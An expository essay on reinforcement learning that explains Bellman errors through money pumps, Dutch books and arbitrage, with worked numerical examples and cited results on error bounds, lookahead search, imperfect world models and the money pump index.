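Even with a fixed table, the grower can also lose money on a bad trade that she never reverses. She would sell her sound apples for 15, and the buyer could sell them at the auction for 20. He makes money by collecting the reward, which a trader who only swaps things round a loop never does.

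### Buying and reselling

Now suppose that an agent buys and sells at the values in its table, and that a reward arrives between two trades. It rates a claim at 10. The claim pays 1 and then turns into a second claim, which the agent rates at 6. Without discounting, the Bellman error is

$$10 - (1 + 6) = 3.$$

A trader sells the agent the first claim for 10. The agent collects the 1, and the trader buys the second claim back for 6. The agent has paid 10 and received 7, so it has lost 3, which equals the Bellman error. The trader ends up with the second claim and 3 more in cash than if he had kept the first claim all along.

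If the agent's first estimate is too low, the trader reverses the trades. Suppose the agent owns the first claim and values it at 4, so the error is 4 − 7 = −3. The trader buys the claim for 4, collects the payment of 1, and sells the second claim to the agent for 6. The agent has received 4, paid 6 and missed the payment of 1, so it has again lost 3.

If money earns interest, so that 0.9 today becomes 1 at the next step, the agent's loss still equals the Bellman error, now with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent who buys at 10 loses 10 − 1 − 0.9 × 6 = 3.6 in today's money.

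The trader only needs to know the agent's two value estimates and the payment between them. He doesn't need to know what the claims are worth, and the second might go on to pay 100 or nothing. The agent has the same information as the trader but loses money because it doesn't put it together. If it worked out before buying what it would get for the claim one step later, it would calculate 1 + 6 = 7 and refuse to pay 10.

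A trader who buys and immediately resells may be unable to profit from a wrong estimate. The grower values the unsorted crate at 8 in her notebook, but it is worth 9.8. If a trader bought it for 8, stored it, and sold the apples back to her at the notebook's values of 14 or 4, he would get −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 on average and lose 0.9. To profit, he has to avoid selling the sound apples to her, because she undervalues those too. If he takes sound apples to the auction and sells bruised ones for juice, he gets 9.8 on average and makes 1.8.

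Some learning systems use trades like these to correct their own estimates. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, built a system of many simple programs, each of which can perform one action. In every state the programs bid for the right to act. The winner pays the second-highest bid, performs its action, collects any reward, and sells the resulting state to the next winner. Its profit is

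$$\text{reward} + \gamma \times \text{next winning bid} - \text{price paid}.$$

If we read the price and the next bid as value estimates, a program's profit is the Bellman error with its sign reversed. A program that pays 10 for a state, earns 1 and sells the next state for 6 loses 3, so it has an incentive to bid less. Chang and colleagues prove that if every program bids what its action is worth when the best actions follow, no program can gain by changing its bid alone. They also give each program an identical copy, so the second-highest bid equals the highest and the winner pays its full estimate. The copies help prevent bubbles, in which programs pay each other more for a state than it will ever earn.

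The idea goes back to John Holland's 1985 "bucket brigade", and a 1990s system called Hayek removed programs that went broke. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents likewise bid for control. They gain wealth if they leave the system in a state that later agents will pay for, and lose it if they leave the system in an unproductive one.

### When the profit is only expected

If chance affects the second value, the trader's profit may no longer be certain. Suppose the first claim pays 1 as before, but then turns into something the agent values at either 10 or 2, with equal probability. The average is still 6 and the Bellman error is still 3. An agent that buys at 10 gains 1 if the second value is 10 and loses 7 if it is 2. The agent loses 3 on average, but a trader who sells it only one claim may end up worse off.

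A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. In *Policy Evaluation and Temporal-Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space*, Jia and Zhou (2021) show that for a fixed policy, the rewards so far plus the value of the current state form a martingale exactly when the values satisfy the Bellman equation. In the example, this total starts at 10 and moves to 11 or 3, which average 7. The Bellman error is the expected drop, which here is 3.

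The error is hard to infer from a single trade, because the agent would gain or lose 4 even at the correct price of 7. Jia and Zhou explain that, for this reason, a learning method should not simply minimise the average squared gap between one estimate and the reward plus the next estimate. In a random environment, that would penalise chance variation along with real errors.

In financial mathematics, an arbitrage is a trading strategy that needs no money to start, can't lose, and has some chance of a gain. In *Collective completeness and pricing hedging duality* (2025), Doldi, Frittelli and Maggis trace the concept to Bruno de Finetti in 1931 and restate a 1990 theorem by Robert Dalang, Andrew Morton and Walter Willinger. The theorem says that a market with discrete time steps has no arbitrage if and only if some set of probabilities makes every discounted price a martingale. The same events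 must be possible under these probabilities as under the real ones, but the two sets can otherwise be quite different.

This requirement is weaker than the Bellman equation. The claim that leads to 11 or 3 would be fairly priced at 10 if the chance of a rise were 7/8, so by itself it offers no arbitrage, even though the agent thinks the chance is ½ and expects to lose 3. If the claim instead led to 7 for certain, no probabilities could make 10 a fair price.

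The trader can still make his profit certain if the agent is also willing to bet at its own odds. He offers an even bet in which the agent wins 4 if the value falls and pays 4 if it rises:

| Value of the second claim | Gain from buying and reselling | Side bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises to 10 | 1 | −4 | −3 |
| falls to 2 | −7 | 4 | −3 |

The agent gives each outcome a probability of ½, so it considers the bet fair. But no single set of probabilities makes both the bet and the price of 10 fair.

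The philosopher David Lewis used the same device against people who plan to depart from Bayes' rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains. Suppose an investor thinks that a survey has an even chance of being favourable, and that a product has an 80 per cent chance of success if it is. After a favourable survey, however, the investor plans to put the chance at only 60 per cent. A bookmaker sells three bets in advance, each fair by the investor's present probabilities:

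| Bet | Price | Pays if the survey is favourable | Pays if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1 if the product succeeds | 0 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |

The investor pays 0.90 in total. If the survey is unfavourable, the investor gets 0.80 back. If it is favourable, the investor gets 0.20 from the third bet and then sells the first bet to the bookmaker for 0.60, which now seems a fair price. That also adds up to 0.80, so the investor loses 0.10 either way.

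The investor values the claim in the first bet at 0.40 today, but its average resale price tomorrow is only ½ × 0.60 = 0.30. The difference of 0.10 is the Bellman error, and the other two bets spread this loss evenly over both results.

Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the bookmaker must know in advance how the investor will depart from Bayes' rule. If the investor might instead put the chance at 90 per cent, the bookmaker would need to make the opposite bets. The trader who resells claims must likewise know what values the agent's table will contain at the next step, and the trade may fail if the agent corrects its table before then.

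A trader who wants a certain profit only needs to look for one within single periods. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing, Formalized in Lean 4* (Coelho, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a market with several periods is free of arbitrage if and only if each period is, given what traders know when it begins. Suppose a strategy is an arbitrage over several periods, so it can't lose overall, and consider its gains just before the last period. If they are negative in some situation, the last period is certain to make up the loss from there, so it is an arbitrage. If they are never negative, then either the earlier periods already contain an arbitrage, or the gains so far are zero and the last period provides one. Repeating the argument on the earlier periods leads to an arbitrage within a single period.

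The theorem also shows that a trader can't make a riskless profit from a consistent agent over a finite number of steps. If the agent's prices satisfy the fixed-policy Bellman equation by its own probabilities, and it bets at those same probabilities, then all its trades are fair by those probabilities. The trader's expected gain by them is therefore zero, so any strategy that could win could also lose. This assumes that there is a limit on how much he can trade and that the agent doesn't rule out anything that can happen.

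### Action values that form a cycle

Many learning agents store a value for each action in each state, usually written Q(s,a), rather than a single value for each state. They pick the action with the highest value. An agent like this can keep returning to the same states.

Suppose the agent can hold any of three computers. At each one, it can keep what it has or pay a fee of 1 to swap for the next. Its table rates "swap" at 5 and "keep" at 4, whichever computer it holds, so it always swaps and pays 3 for each trip round the loop, just like Alex. The fixed-table argument doesn't help, because this agent only compares the ratings of "swap" and "keep" at the computer it holds, and the differences between those ratings need not add up to zero round a loop.

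They do have to add up if they satisfy the Bellman equation. A Bellman backup replaces each estimate with the right side of the equation, calculated from the current table. With a discount factor of 0.9, one backup gives:

| Action | Old estimate | Calculation | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| swap | 5 | −1 + 0.9 × 5 | 3.5 |
| keep | 4 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 | 4.5 |

After the first backup, "keep" has the higher estimate, so the agent stops paying to swap. Its estimates are still far from correct. If the computers bring no rewards, keeping one forever is worth 0, and swapping once and then keeping is worth −1. Further backups bring the estimates closer to these values.

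Action values that satisfy the Bellman optimality equation can't produce such a loop. If swapping were best at all three computers, each computer would be worth −1 plus 0.9 times the value of the next, which comes to −10. But then keeping a computer for one more step would be worth 0.9 × −10 = −9, which is more than −10, so swapping would not be best.

To do the backup, the agent must know the fee and what it will hold after the swap. An agent that learns only from experience would have to pay the fee at least once before it could correct its value estimate.

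### Paying for a duplicate

An agent can also satisfy a Bellman equation perfectly and still pay for something useless, if the equation isn't the ordinary one. Some agents deliberately choose at random, favouring better actions. Under the common softmax rule, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, and a larger β means fewer inferior choices. The soft Bellman equation that goes with this rule replaces the maximum with

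$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \sum_{a} e^{\beta Q(s,a)}.$$

With one action worth q, V is q. With two identical actions, each worth q, V is q + (ln 2)/β. If β = 1, the agent would pay up to 0.69 for a second button that does the same thing as the first. Under the ordinary Bellman equation, the two buttons together are worth only q, so the agent overvalues them by the same amount.

If the duplicate button is available at every future step, it is worth 1/(1 − γ) times as much. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, that is ten times as much, or about 6.9 in total. The trader can then sell a third button, though each new one is worth less than the last. He can't profit by buying the buttons back, because the agent would want as much for each one as it paid.

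Pitis shows that the soft value equals the average value of the agent's choices plus a bonus for the randomness of its policy. Pitis interprets this bonus as the value of being able to choose. The bonus conflicts with independence, which requires the value of a gamble to be a plain average. Pitis avoids the conflict by applying independence only to chance events in the environment, where the axioms lead to the ordinary recursion. Designers can then decide whether to use the soft equation based on whether they think the agent should value having a choice.

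On this view, an agent that pays for more options gets something it values. That is plausible when the options differ, but not when the new option is a second button that does the same thing as the first. Pitis recognises that the softmax rule works badly with similar options. If a language model rates eleven answers equally and ten of them are paraphrases of each other, it will give one of those ten about 91 per cent of the time. One remedy is to sort similar actions into groups, so that near-duplicates compete mainly with each other.

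Another is to give every action a weight in advance, as in the formula in *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration* (2019). With β = 1, this is

$$V(s) = \ln \sum_{a} \pi_0(a)\, e^{Q(s,a)}$$

where the weights π₀ add up to 1. Suppose the agent has one button worth 10 and one worth 0, each with a weight of ½. If a copy of the better button takes half of that button's weight, V doesn't change, and the agent won't pay for the copy. But someone has to recognise that it is a copy. If all three buttons simply get a weight of ⅓, the agent would still pay about 0.29.

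Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, propose rewarding an agent for variety in the states it reaches instead of in its actions. The agent then earns no bonus for alternating between two actions that always lead to the same state.

### Consistent with a false model

All these checks use the agent's own beliefs about rewards and probabilities, which may be wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues' estimates of 9 and 10 for two worthless states are consistent on the only step covered by the data. A trader who sold the agent a claim to the first state for 9 and bought it back at the next step for 10 would make no profit, because with a discount factor of 0.9, 10 at the next step is worth 9 now. But a trader who knew that the claim was worthless could sell it for 9 and not buy it back.

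The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count such losses as Dutch books, and Gustafsson does not count them as money pumps. A bookmaker can work out a Dutch book from the agent's own beliefs and method of evaluating bets, so the loss reveals a defect in the agent.

An observer can find it hard to tell which kind of mistake an agent is making. Suppose a forecaster predicts high demand 80 per cent of the time when demand will be high, and 20 per cent of the time when it will be low. Someone who started at even odds should be 80 per cent sure of high demand after such a forecast. A person who is only 65 per cent sure may be breaking Bayes' rule, or may be applying it correctly but think there is a 50 per cent chance that the forecaster is just tossing a coin. In the second case, they would expect a forecast of high demand 65 per cent of the time when demand will be high and 35 per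 cent of the time when it will be low, so Bayes' rule gives 65 per cent.

Lewis's bets don't work against this person, because they would have quoted 65 per cent before the forecast as well. But if the forecaster is reliable, someone who knows this can still expect to profit by betting on high demand.

Just as freely chosen rewards can make any table consistent, a freely chosen model can justify almost any belief. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, therefore look for ways to test such justifications. Making a signal ten times rarer in every state leaves its relative likelihoods unchanged, so it shouldn't affect the conclusions of someone who trusts the source completely, but it does affect those of someone with doubts. If the forecaster predicted high demand only 8 per cent of the time when demand will be high and 2 per cent when it will be low, the person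 in the example would be only 53 per cent sure of high demand after hearing that forecast. Noor and Yang prove that anyone who is affected by how rare the signal is, but meets all their other conditions for Bayesian updating, is still following Bayes' rule with a model that includes some distrust.

The grower's notebook fits both readings. If she believes the auction pays 14, every entry passes her own test, and a trader who buys her sound apples for 14 makes 6 because he knows the auction pays 20 and she doesn't. If she knows the auction price but goes by the notebook anyway, he can make the same 6 without knowing anything she doesn't.

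## How much can a given Bellman error cost?

The trader who sold a claim and bought it back one step later gained exactly the agent's Bellman error. An agent that uses its estimates to choose actions can lose many times that amount, because one bad choice may reduce its payoff at every later step.

Suppose the grower must lease one of two orchards from next season and can never give it up. One earns 1 every season and the other loses 1 every season. With a discount factor of 0.9, the good orchard is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 when the lease begins, and the bad one is worth −10. She values both at 0 in her notebook. The Bellman error is 0 − (1 + 0.9 × 0) = −1 for the good orchard and 1 for the bad one. Since the leases look equally good to her, she may well sign the bad one. Discounted to today, the bad lease is worth −9 and the good one 9, so the mistake leaves her 18 worse off.

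### The greedy bound

With this discount factor, a Bellman error of 1 can't cost a greedy agent more than 18. A greedy agent always takes the action with the highest reward plus discounted estimate of what follows. If the Bellman error is at most ε in size at every state, the agent's shortfall from the best possible value is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

*Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) credits this bound to Ronald Williams and Leemon Baird, who wrote *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions* (1994).

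To derive the bound, let e be the largest gap between the agent's estimates and the true optimal values. A Bellman backup moves each estimate by at most ε. It also multiplies any error about the next state by γ, so the new estimates are within γe of the optimal values. Therefore e ≤ ε + γe, which gives e ≤ ε/(1 − γ). In the lease example, the bound is 10.

The agent's estimates are also within ε/(1 − γ) of the values it will actually get by acting greedily. The same argument applies because the backup uses the actions that the greedy agent takes.

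Finally, we compare both sets of true values with the estimates *after* the backup, which multiplies the limit on each gap by γ. In the example, the optimal value is at most 9 above the backed-up estimate, and the agent's actual value is at most 9 below it, so the agent's value is at most 18 below the optimal value. If γ were 0.99, this limit would be 198.

An agent can calculate this limit without knowing the optimal values, but it must find the largest Bellman error across all states. Guestrin and colleagues consider the administrator of a computer network in which each machine is either working or broken, so every extra machine doubles the number of states. They show how to find the largest error without listing the states if each machine directly affects only a few others. They tested their planning methods on problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states.

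A similar bound uses the error in the value estimates. If every estimate is within e of the optimal value, a greedy agent loses at most 2γe/(1 − γ). The agent misjudges each action by at most γe, so the one it picks is at most 2γe worse than the best. It may repeat the mistake at every step, so the total loss is at most 2γe × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γe/(1 − γ). *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2020) attributes this bound to Singh and Yee, whose note *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* presents it as a guarantee that small errors can't produce arbitrarily bad performance.

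*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the same limit for agents that apply a risk measure to the next state's value instead of averaging it.

In the lease example the value error is 10, so this second bound allows a loss of up to 180. The first bound is ten times tighter there because it uses the fact that the notebook nearly satisfies the Bellman equation.

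### Average errors and chosen states

Both bounds depend on the largest error, which can be high even when the average is low. Fujimoto and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy, the value error at a state is exactly 1/(1 − γ) times the average Bellman error over the states the policy goes on to visit, with earlier visits weighted more heavily.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the Bellman error is 1 at one state in a thousand and zero at all the others. If the policy visits every state equally often, the value error is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. If an opponent can keep the agent in the bad state, the value error is 10.

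A trader who decides which claims to offer has this kind of control. He can search the agent's table for its worst entry and trade only in that claim. The agent may have found a tiny average error in its estimates over a million ordinary trades, but those trades don't come from the states he will choose.

The problem can also arise without an opponent, since a greedy agent is drawn to states it overvalues. *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (2016) compared learning methods that minimise the Bellman error with methods that directly maximise a policy's average value. According to Fujimoto and colleagues, it concluded that the Bellman error is informative only if the sampled states match those the optimal policy visits.

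### Large errors that cost nothing

The greedy bound is an upper limit, and the actual loss may be zero. Suppose a robot can drive to one of three rooms, where it will receive 2, 5 or 9, and there are no other rewards. If it doubles all three values, its Bellman errors in the rooms are 2, 5 and 9, but it still drives to the best room. In an endless problem, adding 100 to every correct value creates a Bellman error of 100 − 0.9 × 100 = 10 at every state. The greedy bound then allows a loss of up to 180, but the agent loses nothing because the extra amount is the same for every action.

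A robot with much smaller measured errors can do worse. Suppose it swaps the values of the best and worst rooms, then correctly calculates the value of every other location from the swapped values. The Bellman error is zero everywhere outside the rooms, but the robot drives to the room worth 2 instead of the one worth 9. The greedy bound still holds because the error is 7 in each of the two swapped rooms, but the robot can't detect those errors until it learns what the rooms are worth.

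In some problems, small errors also cause much less loss than the greedy bound suggests. *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?* (2024) proves that, in problems with continuous states and actions, the loss is at most proportional to the square of the Bellman error if certain stability conditions hold and the estimates are close enough to the correct ones. Cutting the error to a tenth then cuts the limit on the loss to a hundredth.

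A dial shows why this is plausible. If the payoff falls by the square of the distance from the best setting, an agent that sets the dial 0.1 too high loses only 0.01. The grower has no such protection because she can't choose a lease that is only slightly worse than the best one.

### A poor measure of accuracy

Fujimoto and colleagues asked whether the Bellman error indicates how accurate an agent's value estimates are. For a fixed policy, the Bellman error equals the value error at the current state minus the discount factor γ times the expected value error at the next state, so errors in the same direction partly cancel.

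With γ = 0.99, an agent that overestimates every value by 100 has a Bellman error of 1. An agent whose estimates are each randomly 1 too high or 1 too low has the same expected absolute Bellman error, although its estimates are a hundred times closer to the truth. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that ranking two value functions by Bellman error can give the opposite order to ranking them by their distance from the true values, by an arbitrarily wide margin.

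If the largest Bellman error is 1, we can conclude only that the largest value error lies between 1/(1 + γ) and 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that range is about 0.5 to 100.

They also compared training methods on simulated robots. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts the estimates on both sides of the Bellman equation to bring them together. Fitted Q-evaluation calculates the right side from an older copy of the estimates and adjusts only the left side to match. They used both methods to estimate the value of a fixed expert policy, with data from either that policy or noisy versions of it. In the noisiest data, half the actions were random and the rest had noise added.

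The table shows the results for two of the five robots. The Bellman error is a mean square, and the value error is a percentage of the average true value:

| Robot and data | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert data | 0.96 | 3% | 38.96 | 3% |
| HalfCheetah, noisiest data | 0.09 | 50% | 144.04 | 25% |
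| Humanoid, expert data | 1.11 | 6% | 45.58 | 2% |
| Humanoid, noisiest data | 0.07 | 63% | 483.69 | 10% |

On the noisiest Humanoid data, residual minimisation had a Bellman error thousands of times smaller than fitted Q-evaluation's, but a value error six times larger. Fitted Q-evaluation was more accurate on every noisy dataset. The noisy data lacked many of the steps the expert policy would have taken, so residual minimisation could satisfy the Bellman equation by changing its estimates for situations where the data could not correct them.

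Fujimoto and colleagues found that lower Bellman error did go with lower value error when they used data from the expert policy and compared value functions trained by the same method, and they don't conclude that the Bellman error is useless. Their experiments measured only how accurately the methods valued a fixed policy, and an agent with inaccurate values may still choose well.

### Looking further ahead

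The grower could have avoided the bad lease by thinking one season further ahead. She would have seen that one orchard earns 1 in its first season and the other loses 1, and the notebook's zeros for later seasons wouldn't have mattered.

Programs that search ahead do this routinely. They consider sequences of h actions, add up the rewards along the way, and use their value estimates only for the states at the end. *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that an h-step search picks the same action as a greedy agent whose estimates have gone through h − 1 Bellman backups. Each backup shrinks the largest value error by at least a factor of γ. If the original value error is at most e, the bound from Singh and Yee becomes

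$$\frac{2\gamma^{h}e}{1-\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.9 and e = 1, the limit falls from 18 for a one-step search to about 7 for ten steps, 2.4 for twenty and 0.1 for fifty.

Sikchi and colleagues give a smaller limit, with 1 − γ^h in place of 1 − γ. It is correct for an agent that carries out all h steps before replanning. But most searching agents replan after each step, and they can lose more than this limit.

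Suppose an agent can collect a prize of 16 at any step, after which nothing more happens. It plans two steps ahead with discount factor γ = 0.9. Its estimates are correct except that it rates the state one step after collecting at 1 and the state two steps after at −1, when both are worth 0. It therefore values collecting now at 16 − 0.81 × 1 = 15.19 and waiting one step before collecting at 0.9 × 16 + 0.81 × 1 = 15.21. The agent waits, and because it finds the same advantage in waiting each time it plans again, it never collects the prize.

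The agent never collects the prize, so it loses 16, just under the limit of 16.2 for an agent that replans at every step. The smaller limit would have been about 8.5. If the agent had carried out both steps of its first plan, it would have collected the prize at the second step. It procrastinates like the agent with a fixed two-step horizon, but its preferences are consistent and only its estimates are wrong.

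Search can also help while an agent is still learning its estimates. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies agents that approximate values as a weighted sum of a few features. It gives an example in which the errors grow without limit if the agent doesn't look far enough ahead. With enough lookahead, the effect of the approximation shrinks exponentially as the search gets deeper, but errors made by the search itself don't.

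### Planning with a wrong model

Searching ahead requires a model of what each action leads to, and the model may be wrong. Sikchi and colleagues' limit therefore includes a term for model errors, which accumulate over the planned steps. They argue that a longer search helps when the value estimates are worse than the model. Their system learned both the model and the value estimates, and outperformed earlier methods on a range of simulated robot tasks.

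*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines when a wrong model leads an agent to prefer the wrong policy. It defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. The agent's own search for a high score exploits the model, since it may settle on a policy that does well only there.

Such reversals are almost unavoidable. If an agent can vary its action probabilities even slightly in every direction, any model whose ranking of policies differs from the true ranking must reverse some pair of them. This excludes the trivial case where every policy is equally good. Without such a reversal, every small change that improved a policy in the model would also improve it in reality, and the paper proves that the two rankings would then be identical. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are close to optimal.

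Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also calculates when large ones are impossible. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any set of next states. Let m be the largest reversal the designer will tolerate. A reversal exceeds m if the model prefers one policy by more than m and reality prefers the other by more than m. No such reversal can occur if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

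$$H(m,\delta) = \frac{(1+m) + \sqrt{(1-m)^2 + 4m/\delta}}{2}.$$

The paper calls this the safe horizon and proves that any longer horizon is unsafe for some pair of models with the same δ. If δ is 0.01 and the designer tolerates reversals of up to 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A discount factor of 0.9 has an effective horizon of 10, so it is safe, but a discount factor of 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100, so it isn't guaranteed to be safe.

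We can also solve the formula for the largest possible reversal at a given discount factor. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, it is about 0.83 out of a maximum total reward of 10. With γ = 0.99, it is about 50 out of 100. The same model error is therefore far more dangerous for an agent that cares about the distant future. A simpler and more cautious rule is to keep the effective horizon below √(m/δ).

The agent's own Bellman error gives no warning of this, since the agent calculates it from the same wrong model.

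### Nearly consistent discounting

Inconsistent preferences can also cause large losses or almost none. Lattimore and Hutter prove a limit on the loss for an agent whose discount weights change slightly from one date to the next. The loss is the value of the best original plan minus the value of what the agent actually does, both calculated with the first date's weights.

Let D(j, k) be the total difference between the weights used at dates j and k, counting only rewards from the later of the two dates onward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most

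$$\eta + D(1,t) + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} D(k,k+1),$$

where t is the first date by which the original plan has at most η of its expected value still to come. For example, if any two discount vectors differ by at most 0.001 in total and t is 100, the loss is at most 0.1 plus η. Rounding errors in a consistent set of weights are therefore nearly harmless. Cutting off rewards beyond a fixed distance also does little damage if the distance is large enough. (Before applying the formula, we should put the vectors on the same scale, since rescaling them affects D but not the agent's choices.)

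Lattimore and Hutter also describe an agent that loses almost as much as the formula allows. At each date it ignores the present reward and gives the same small weight to every later reward up to a final date. It could start a stream of rewards close to 1, but the stream gets slightly better each time it waits, so it keeps waiting until it has time to collect only one reward. For the procrastinator with a fixed two-step horizon, successive discount vectors differ by 1, so the formula's limit on the loss grows by 1 at every step and soon becomes too large to be useful.

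### Small arbitrage and near-coherence

The most a trader can gain from an agent can also measure how inconsistent the agent's beliefs are. Nascimento (2023), in *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior*, proves that the largest gain from bets of limited size equals the distance between the agent's probabilities and the nearest coherent ones. The theorem is about probabilities, not value estimates.

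One application is to a planner who should base a forecast on a weighted average of expert opinions. Suppose one expert puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent and another at 50 per cent, but the planner puts it at 60 per cent. The nearest weighted average of the experts' figures is 50 per cent. The planner's distance from it is the sum of the differences for rain and for dry weather, 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

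A trader offers the planner a bet that pays 1 if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't. The planner values the bet at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and would pay that much for it. The experts value it at −0.4 and 0, so if the trader sells it for 0.2, the trader gains at least 0.2 on average, whichever expert is right. No other bet with payoffs between −1 and 1 guarantees a larger average gain.

The limit on the size of the bet is essential because a trader who could sell a thousand such bets would gain a thousand times as much. The profit from buying and reselling claims likewise depends on how many the agent will trade before it corrects its estimates.

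### The money pump index

Economists have measured inconsistency in real purchases, where they can observe what people spend but not what they believe. Echenique and colleagues proposed the money pump index in 2011, and Kader (2026) illustrates it with a small example in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*.

A shopper buys one basket for 11 when a second would have cost 8. On another day, at different prices, the shopper buys the second basket for 9 when the first would have cost 7. Each choice suggests that the shopper prefers the basket they bought, so the choices contradict each other. Someone who could buy each basket at the other day's prices would pay 7 + 8 = 15 and could sell them to the shopper for 11 + 9 = 20. The profit of 5 is a quarter of the shopper's spending, so the index for this pair of purchases is 25 per cent.

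A shopper's overall index is the average over all cycles, which can involve many purchases. The number of possible cycles grows so quickly that calculating the exact average is impractical for large datasets. With 25 purchases, there are more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten. Researchers have therefore often looked only at cycles of up to four purchases. Kader instead puts the purchases in random orders, extracts a manageable set of cycles from each, and weights them to correct for short cycles turning up more often. The estimate approaches the exact average as the number of random orders grows.

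Kader applied the method to the grocery purchases of 494 households over 26 weeks. Of these households, 396 made choices that contradicted each other. Their average index was about 6.1 per cent, and the highest was about 28 per cent. The older method gave almost the same average, so ignoring longer cycles made little difference in these data.

These percentages are hypothetical profits, since nobody could go back and buy an earlier month's groceries at a later month's prices. A household may also have contradicted itself because its tastes or circumstances changed during the 26 weeks.

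The index also doesn't measure losses from consistently applying wrong values. If the grower always shopped according to one fixed table, her index would be zero no matter how wrong the table was, and she could still sign the lease that costs her 18.
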